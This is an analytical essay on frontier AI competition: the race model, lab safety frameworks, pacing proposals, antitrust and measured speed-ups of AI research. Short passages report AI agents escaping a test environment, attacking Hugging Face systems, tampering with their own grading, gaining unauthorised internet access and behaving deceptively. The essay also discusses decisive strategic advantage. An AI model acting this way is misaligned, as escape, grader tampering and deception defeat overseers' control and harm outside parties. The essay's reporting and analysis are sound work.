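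Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation mostly slows intermediate releases, which depend on refining an existing model, while limits on rented compute would hurt the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. Z.ai seems to face both problems. Its GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, was already behind schedule in November, partly because of safeguards against distillation, and the new rule could delay it into 2027.

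Compute limits may matter more now than they did two years ago. OpenAI's perplexity figures suggest that its pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and most of its progress came from later stages of training, which are easier to imitate. Pretraining has improved considerably since then. If that continues, a follower short of chips will find it harder to keep up by copying the leader's answers.

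Huawei's chips are Chinese developers' main alternative to Nvidia's. DeepSeek and Z.ai have both worked with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend processors, and DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's programming system to Huawei's. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough capacity for training. He expects it to become clear in 2027 whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance that leading Western developers get.

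## Does competition make developers take more risks?

When the leading companies are only weeks apart, a developer that stops for two months of extra testing may lose its place. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this pressure, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI and each can go faster by skimping on safety. The model predicts that a close race between bitter rivals is very dangerous. AI companies have partly behaved this way, but OpenAI and Anthropic also accepted expensive delays in 2026 while competitors were right behind them.

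### The race model

Each team has a level of capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

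Suppose that all capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by d. The follower has two options:

- It can stay behind. The leader then succeeds with probability s, so the follower expects s(1 − e).
- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − d. It then wins, and expects about s − d.

The follower stays behind only if s − d ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ d/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as d/e without being overtaken, or complete safety if d/e is more than 1.

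With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. The follower then expects a payoff of 0.1 whether it stays behind or overtakes. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5 instead, the follower would expect 0.25 from staying behind and 0.4 from overtaking, so it would overtake.

| Leader's advantage (d) | Safety if e = 0.1 | Safety if e = 0.5 | Safety if e = 1 |
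|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The basic case for an agreement to slow down is that both teams would do better if both took full precautions, but neither can bring this about alone. In the example, the leader's expected payoff would rise from 0.2 to 1 and the follower's from 0.1 to 0.5, and the leader would still win. However, a follower facing a fully cautious leader can expect almost 0.9 by cutting corners.

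### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also asked how the danger changes with the number of teams and with what they know. The table shows what their formulas give when e = 1 and each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 2.

| What teams know | Chance of disaster, 2 teams | Chance of disaster, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
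| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, partly because the best two teams are then likely to be closer in capability. An exception occurs when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking for winning. Then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

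More surprisingly, the race model is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because a team that sees a rival close behind has a strong reason to cut its precautions. If enmity is low and capability matters little, though, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. AI companies now know a lot about each other from public tests, and in November OpenAI published figures on an unreleased system. If the race model is right, such openness could make the race more dangerous.

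These results depend on strong assumptions: there is a single race, only the first AI counts, precautions always slow development, customers don't pay for safety, and teams can't make binding promises. These assumptions describe a contest for a decisive strategic advantage reasonably well, but they poorly describe the chatbot market, where Google lost the lead twice and kept earning money. If coming second does a company little harm, e is small and even a narrow lead allows full safety. The danger therefore depends heavily on whether companies believe that one system will be decisive.

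The model may also understate the risk. In it, a team without rivals chooses complete safety because a disaster would cost it everything it could gain, but a real company would bear only part of the harm. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates three reasons for going too fast: impatience for the rewards, harm that falls on others, and the contest for first place. An agreement between competitors would mostly address the contest. The other two reasons apply even to a monopolist, so it might also need regulation.

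### Models with different results

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), summarized in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about dangerous technology in a more recent model. Two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance while a safety threshold rises, and a disaster would hurt both. Racing forever can be an equilibrium if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model ignorance helps. The difference is probably due to repetition, which lets firms respond to each other's restraint, but only if they can observe it.

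*To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which unsafe teams move faster and save the cost of precautions, but risk a disaster that wipes out their own winnings. The best policy depends on how far away the goal is. Teams that ignore safety tend to win at society's expense when the goal can be reached soon, but if it is distant, society would gain from more risk-taking under some conditions. The model assumes that only the unsafe team loses its winnings in a disaster, which may be true of an ordinary failed product but hardly of a disaster that harms everyone.

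*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) matched people in pairs and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Players took more risks when they were behind. In the public version of the 2013 model, by contrast, the leader cuts its safety until the follower has no reason to overtake. If companies behave like the players, the greatest danger may come from a company in second or third place. But the experiment is weak evidence about companies, because volunteers in a game have no safety staff, regulators or customers.

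### Testing and release dates

OpenAI has the best-documented record of shorter testing. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned reports in April 2025 that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. According to the Financial Times, testers who once had months now sometimes had days. One GPT-4 tester said that they found some dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient.

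This roughly fits the formula d/e. OpenAI had a long lead with GPT-4 and took about seven months to release it. By 2025 Google and others were close behind, and OpenAI's tests were short. But OpenAI was also releasing models far more often, and each one usually differed less from the last, so it was reasonable to test each model somewhat less.

GPT-4o is the clearest case of a launch date shortening safety tests. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed its main safety tests of the model into one week to meet a launch date in May. OpenAI presented GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, so it quite likely chose that date because of Google, though it may have had other reasons. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

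Other developers have had similar episodes. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety document weeks later. xAI launched Grok 4 that July without one. Anthropic changed its security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. The change removed the requirement to protect the model against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic (2026) describes this as a minor revision. The company argued that few employees could steal a model and that the dangers in question came mainly from large numbers of users. That may be right, but the timing invites suspicion because Anthropic revised the standard just before it had to meet it.

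### Clauses about competitors

The leading developers publish frameworks describing the precautions they will take as models become more dangerous. Several let the developer's precautions depend on what others do.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a section on "marginal risk" to its *Preparedness Framework*. If another developer builds or releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering them doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer (OpenAI, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*). Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the section soon after it appeared.

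The conditions are real limits, but they still allow a gradual decline in safety. Suppose, for illustration, that a careless developer has created a 10% risk of some disaster, and that five others each add one percentage point by relaxing their safeguards. Each of the five is still safer than the careless developer and can plausibly call its own contribution small, but together they have raised the risk by half, to 15%.

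The 2025 text remained in use well into 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August it announced a rewrite, but it was still using the existing thresholds on 1 September. That day, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated a model "Critical" for the first time, because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws.

Anthropic's policy has changed more. The 2023 version committed the company to pause if its safeguards could not keep up with its models, with an exception for extreme emergencies. A footnote in the 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was already creating the same danger. In February 2026 the company dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cited an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments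 made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also lists commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
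| All competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first row closely resembles the race model, because the caution Anthropic promises depends on its lead. The table has no row for a close race against a careless competitor, which is the most dangerous case in the model. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it has not committed to doing so.

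Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on, and so made future coordination between companies and governments harder. He also credited the earlier policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, and with influencing state laws in California and New York. So voluntary promises spread, but Anthropic, which started the practice, found its central promise too burdensome to keep.

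Google DeepMind put a similar condition in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. It recommended some safeguards to the whole industry, and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Google has since revised the framework, so the wording may have changed. Semafor reported in early 2026 that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind doubted that any one company could slow down without regulation.

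### The delays of 2026

OpenAI's behavior in the second half of 2026 is the best evidence that competition does not always make developers take more risks. In July, about 1,200 of its AI agents escaped from a test environment. Hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the grading of their own test, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight.

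OpenAI then paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said that researchers would have to wait "as long as it takes" for their projects to meet the new requirements (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). The new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. At that rate, the previous budget for six training runs would cover five.

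In a second incident, on 20 September, a model in training used a misconfigured network service to get limited internet access. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. That month OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

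Anthropic also chose to wait, postponing the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It said no security incident had prompted the delay. It also imposed a 14-day ban on using new models that advance the frontier for research on their successors, and moved more than 100 employees from capability work to safety and alignment, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Dario Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)).

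Amodei argues that caution can also give a company an advantage. He asks new recruits who came to Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have the same effect. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the idea but pointed out that candidates may name such a practice mainly to please Anthropic. Amodei also has an interest in describing his company as one that others imitate. If he is right, though, precautions don't always slow a company down, because a careful company gets better staff.

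### What would settle the matter?

If competition makes companies less careful, a company should be least careful when a rival is about to overtake it. If companies respond mainly to danger, they should delay releases after bad test results, however close their rivals are. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 favors the second explanation, because it came in the same month that Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and two weeks before Google released Gemini 4 Argon.

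The case isn't decisive, however. OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, so it had less to lose by waiting than a company with nothing to sell. A model that strays from its instructions is also a worse product, so a company might shelve it for commercial reasons alone. Regulators were watching as well. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, disclosed on 30 September that it had been investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others for weeks, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*.

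Precautions that customers don't notice would be a better test. A business wants a model that follows instructions, but it gains little when the developer guards the model's weights against spies or prevents strangers from using it to design a weapon. If a rival is gaining on companies, the race account is probably right if they cut these precautions and keep only the visible ones, and doubtful if they maintain them. Outsiders can rarely check this, so evaluators with access inside the companies are useful as a source of evidence as well as a safeguard.

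The evidence so far supports a moderate version of the race account. Competition has shortened testing and weakened promises that companies made in advance, but a serious incident can still stop a leading company for weeks. That fits Fudenberg and Koh's result that high risk rules out perpetual racing. It also means companies may slow down only after something has gone wrong.

### "Better us than them"

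Developers who consider AI dangerous often give the same reason for building it anyway. Sam Altman gave it before founding OpenAI, when he wrote that someone other than Google should get there first. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the alternative to building AI is to deprive people of its benefits or to leave it to authoritarian powers. The argument has three premises:

1. Someone will build very powerful AI soon, whatever we do.
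2. We would build it more safely than whoever would otherwise be first.
3. By taking part, we reduce the total risk, even after counting any extra competition we cause.
4. Therefore we should build it.

The first premise is plausible for any single company, because several developers are within months of the frontier and would soon reach the same point if one left. It is much less plausible for all of them together. Each company treats its rivals' progress as fixed, although those rivals are also reacting to it. If the leaders of the biggest companies would all rather go slower, as they said in September, the pace is partly within their control.

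The second premise can't be true of everyone who believes it. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI over its direction. Some developer must be the safest, but founders are poor judges of whether it is theirs. Amodei (2026) gives the premise some support in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that the risk depends heavily on how developers train, test and restrain their models. If so, it matters who builds them. But Free Press Journal noted that Anthropic, too, found that its models had breached real systems during tests.

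Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. Suppose a rival working alone would have a 30% chance of causing a disaster. If we join the race, the added pressure raises the rival's risk to 40%, while ours is 20%. If we win half the time, the average risk is still 30%. Joining reduces the risk only if we win more often or the pressure is weaker.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing between countries could add to the danger by leaving less time for alignment research, drawing money away from safety, encouraging secrecy and making cooperation with China harder. Officials who fear a rival enough might even accept a double-digit chance of losing control. In the race model, e represents how bad each side believes the other's victory would be, and the higher it is, the fewer precautions each side takes. "Better us than them" is a claim that the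 rival's victory would be bad, so using it to justify joining the race to make it safer can make the race more dangerous once several developers accept it.

Anthropic's policy contains a more careful version of this argument. If responsible developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and those that paused would lose the ability to do safety research and to influence the rest. This seems right about a long pause, since research on the safety of frontier models requires access to them. It is less convincing as a reason to be first. Mowshowitz objects that a company can set a good example from second place, and that Anthropic's attempt to lead in both safety and capability encourages others to race on both.

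### Proposals to slow down together

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. On 12 September Amodei published his first essay on pacing AI development, and the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

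Amodei proposed starting with outside evaluators who would have offices, badges and laptops inside the companies. Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress would follow, with government help, and then agreements with authoritarian governments. The Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes his view that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage. In the model, if everyone slows down equally, d stays the same and the order of finish doesn't change.

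Developers that slow down can lose their lead if others don't join them. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose the lead is nine months, the Americans slow to two-thirds of their former pace, and the Chinese developers keep theirs. The lead then shrinks by a month every three months and disappears after 27 months. That leaves time for a moderate slowdown but not an indefinite one, and there would be less time if Chinese developers were speeding up.

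On 29 September the heads of several leading companies signed the first formal agreement, a one-page accord with President Trump on internal monitoring, verification teams, outside auditors and board oversight. Little in it was binding, and AI Central complained that the accord had no deadlines or penalties and fell short of what the companies had publicly demanded that month.

In his November essay, Amodei argued that a law should require frontier developers to assess risks before using a model internally as well as before selling it. Government agencies or authorized third parties would test models and could block unacceptable ones, and evaluators would work inside the companies. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build its successor. Regulators could also stop the training or release of models whose safeguards didn't match their abilities.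 Amodei opposes a general pause.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competition. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* made a similar charge and added that METR, an evaluator Amodei favors, has ties to Anthropic through one of its funders. The charge has some basis, because compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies, and a company near the front benefits from rules that make it harder for others to catch up. But the plan would apply to frontier developers, which are already very rich, and the waiting period would most hurt the company with the strongest model. Anthropic also imposed a shorter waiting period on itself, which a company interested only in hampering others would not do.

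A self-serving proposal can still be sensible, so the details of a law matter more than its author's motives. Most of the objection would no longer apply if the rules started only above a high level of capability and the companies neither chose nor paid the evaluators. Another critic, the startup founder Brivael Le Pogam, worries about the regulator. According to Freedom Bunker, he complained that Amodei wrote pages about controlling AI and nothing about controlling officials with the power to shut it down.

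### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

American antitrust law makes it risky for developers to agree privately on the pace of their work. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explain that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Good intentions are a weak defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The justices held that anyone who thinks competition is bad for safety must take that argument to Congress.

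Antitrust law is strict about agreements between competitors for a good reason. If companies were allowed to agree to slow down for safety, they might also agree to delay safety measures. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the major American carmakers of using a joint research program to delay equipment that reduced pollution.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partly protects joint research and standard-setting from antitrust claims. It requires courts to weigh the benefits of such projects, and it limits damages if the participants notify the government. It would probably protect joint work on safety tests better than it would protect an agreement to train fewer models. The Defense Production Act lets the president approve some voluntary agreements and gives the companies involved a defense against antitrust claims.

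According to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026), Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss joint limits. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before acting on safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse".

Altman is right about much of what the companies could do. Any of them can legally delay a model on its own, admit evaluators or publish its safety methods, and they can lobby together for a law that binds them all. They need legal protection mainly to promise one another that each will hold back if the others do, which is the step the race model implies. A law that set the same limits for every American developer would make that promise unnecessary, but it would not bind developers in China.

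## Could one company's lead become decisive?

The race model assumes that only the first powerful AI counts. Nick Bostrom, who helped to write it, argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that whether anyone gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for world domination, depends heavily on how fast AI advances. If AI went from roughly human level to far beyond it in a few days, the leading project would almost certainly finish before any other had started. If the same change took decades, several projects would go through it together and none would get far ahead. Bostrom thought that a transition lasting months or years could produce either outcome.

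Suppose, for illustration, that AI becomes a thousand times more capable over the transition, at a steady growth rate, and that the follower reaches each stage three months after the leader.

| Length of the transition | Leader's capability compared with the follower's when the leader finishes |
|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | 5.6 times |
| 6 months | 32 times |
| 3 months or less | 1,000 times |

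The lead is three months in every row, but the result resembles domination only in the lower rows. "A thousand times more capable" has no agreed meaning, so the table illustrates Bostrom's reasoning rather than predicting an outcome.

Bostrom expected a fairly quick transition because AI would eventually do much of the work of improving AI. He described the rate of improvement as the skilled effort applied to the problem divided by recalcitrance, his term for how hard further progress is. Once a system does most of the research itself, each improvement adds to that effort, so progress accelerates unless recalcitrance grows at least as fast.

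Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, agreed that automated research could produce an explosion in capability. He expected many specialized systems to take over research tasks one by one, improving the technology as a whole rather than a single machine. On this view, an AI that rewrites itself has no special role. By the time one was likely to appear, superhuman AI services would already exist, and it would have no great advantage over them.

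But one company can own many systems. Anthropic's researchers now work somewhat as Drexler imagined, handing particular tasks to AI while people keep overall direction, but Anthropic owns the systems they use. Drexler's argument is a reason to doubt that one machine will outgrow the rest of the world, but a much weaker reason to doubt that one company will. Whether one company does depends on how soon others get equally good systems.

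### The research feedback loop

AI research goes in cycles. Researchers have an idea, write code to test it, run the experiment on chips and study the result. If the idea works, they use it to train the next model. That model helps them with the next round of ideas, code and analysis, which creates a feedback loop.

At first the model only saves people time. In June, Anthropic used the term "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI systems designing, building and training their successors without people directing each step. According to Fortune (2026), the company wrote that this had not yet happened but could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for.

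If AI speeds up only part of the research cycle, the whole cycle speeds up much less than that part. Suppose a cycle takes ten days: four of coding, four of waiting for an experiment and two of thinking. If AI makes coding eight times faster, the cycle still takes six and a half days, so research is only about 1.5 times as fast. Even with instant coding, the cycle would take six days. To go much faster, the company would need more chips to run experiments on, or AI that also chooses better experiments.

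Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff added eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models to this figure, and in all of them coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. This result assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which may not be true. Kwa noted that some colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, disagreed.

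The loop could also run without speeding up progress. Suppose each stage of progress doubles the pace of research. If the first stage takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes three, so progress would in theory become infinitely fast within two years. But if each stage also needs twice as much research as the last, every stage takes a year. Real research is probably somewhere in between, and nobody knows where.

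### When one company speeds up first

The effect on competition depends on how soon rivals speed up too. In the example below, the leader starts three months ahead and immediately doubles its pace. The numbers are months of progress at the old pace, counted from where the follower starts.

| Months elapsed | Leader | Follower that never speeds up | Gap | Follower that doubles its pace after 3 months | Gap |
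|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 15 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| 12 | 27 | 12 | 15 | 21 | 6 |

If a company with a three-month lead doubles its pace and its follower never speeds up, the gap after a year is 15 months of progress at the original pace. It keeps growing from there. If the follower also doubles its pace three months after the leader does, the gap settles at six months of progress. The follower now covers that distance in three months, so the leader's lead in time is still three months.

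More generally, suppose the leader starts L months ahead and multiplies its pace by k, and the follower does the same D months later. The gap settles at L + (k − 1)D months of progress at the old pace, and dividing this by k gives the lead time. When k is very large, the lead time is close to D, so it depends mostly on the follower's delay in speeding up rather than on the original lead.

Even a short delay could leave a large gap in capability. If k is 10 and both L and D are three months, the follower ends up behind by 30 months of progress at the old pace. AI advanced roughly that far between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and the autumn of 2025. The difference was commercially enormous, but a company with the later models probably couldn't have dominated a world that had GPT-4. A decisive lead would require a larger speed-up, a longer delay, or some threshold at which a modest improvement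 gives its owner much more power.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

The best evidence on how far the loop has progressed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks from 12 August, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on test scores, compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models.

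On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

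METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration in Anthropic's pace. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that without AI's help the pace would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old rate. This figure is a judgment, since METR could not observe Anthropic working without AI, and METR called it substantially uncertain. It also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

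Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure for their own productivity. In informal polls and interviews, users of the company's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* People may overestimate their gains, some of the extra work may have little value, and experiments still take time and chips. So the two figures don't necessarily conflict, but the measured pace of progress is the better guide to competition.

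METR itself listed reasons why the estimate could be wrong, and uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces them in German. The estimate could be too high because the index favors tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow. It could be too low because some growth rates have risen recently and the index has sometimes understated practical effects.

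The concern about slow earlier progress seems important. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, almost a year after METR's comparison period began. Reasoning models have generally improved much faster than other models, although Epoch AI found no acceleration on one of its four measures of capability. So Anthropic's earlier rate partly reflects an older method, and some of the speed-up may come from replacing it.

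Outsiders could hardly have detected the acceleration from public releases. Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The Indian Express reported that three of these models had finished training between July and October.

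Readers can't check METR's main conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the redactions, which include estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR said it saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but also that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

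Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. If he is right, Anthropic knows something about speeding up research that its rivals have not worked out, and they would take longer to catch up. The secrecy also makes it harder for governments to judge whether one company is extending its lead.

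### Anthropic's threshold

Five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for accelerated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that meeting the threshold takes as much progress in one year as Anthropic would make in two at its baseline pace. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration. A company that doubled its pace just by hiring more people would not meet the threshold.

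Anthropic can meet the threshold by observing such a doubling or by expecting one. It based its decision on expectations, citing future models and its overall rate of progress rather than observations of current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. That statement is compatible with the decision, which was about where the company's research is heading rather than about a single model.

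The announcement therefore adds less to METR's estimate than it may seem to. Anthropic did not disclose which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. It does have good reason to act on forecasts, because test scores show faster research only after it has happened. In the same series of filings, Anthropic admitted that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterward.

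In August, Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), called it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed that threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report. The margins of error are too wide for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to be meaningful in itself. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations still leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

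### What Google measured

Google came to a different conclusion in October, when its *Gemini 4 Argon* safety report found no significant acceleration of AI research overall and rated the risk as low for now. The evidence included a survey of 12 senior leaders and specialists, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI was writing more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but staff delegated only 11.9% of code changes entirely to agents in September, up from 7.5% in April.

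Google also used an internal index of 92 tests, on which Gemini's score had risen by 0.118 points a month since 1 April, compared with 0.091 before. That is about 30% faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. It is therefore unclear from Google's data whether progress accelerated. Even if the increase was real, it would fall at the bottom of the range that METR considered unsurprising for Anthropic.

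Argon scored above the trend, but Google did not attribute that to AI's help with research. But co-founder Sergey Brin said that same week that Gemini was already helping to build its successor. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over the day-to-day running of DeepMind from Hassabis in August, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains.

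The interview came more than a month after the safety report, so Google's situation may have changed. AI could also contribute a lot to each model without speeding up overall progress, if each improvement is harder to find than the last. But executives promoting a product have a reason to emphasize self-improvement, and a company writing about its risks has a reason to play it down. Without newer measurements, the survey and the index are better evidence than either man's remarks.

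### Are rivals speeding up together?

If the feedback loop strongly favored whoever was ahead, Anthropic should have extended its lead during 2026. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes a near-consensus among insiders around the start of the year that Anthropic had moved ahead in the areas that mattered. Its lead was especially strong in coding agents, the tool most useful for speeding up AI research. Yet by October a public Google model had tied with Anthropic's strongest release of the previous month on one index and passed Anthropic on another.

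That is moderate evidence against a runaway lead. Anthropic may be further ahead with models it has not released, and Google could draw on far more money and chips than most followers. The loop may also have been too weak until recently to show up in the rankings.

OpenAI seems to have achieved a similar speed-up early. *My picture of the present in AI*, which predates the announcement of Claude Mythos, put the speed-up in research engineering at about 1.6 times at both OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. This is one observer's estimate and covers engineering, not research as a whole. If it is roughly right, the delay between the two companies was short, as in the example where the lead time stays at three months.

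Specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told Gladstone AI, a consulting firm, that they expected full recursive self-improvement to begin within three to 12 months, iXBT reported. Two companies that start at opposite ends of that range, nine months apart, could end up in very different positions, though a one-month gap probably wouldn't have that effect.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's listing documents as a plan to "close the loop" of AI research, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. The warning suggests that Anthropic's leaders expect others to attempt the same thing. It doesn't prove that they are worried, because companies have to dwell on what could go wrong in such documents.

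### From a better model to power over rivals

A company that did pull far ahead would still need to turn its lead into dominance. It would need enough compute to run its models and a use for them that gave it power over others. It would also have to keep rivals from copying the models and governments from stopping it. The evidence about the early parts of this path is good, but the last part is conjecture.

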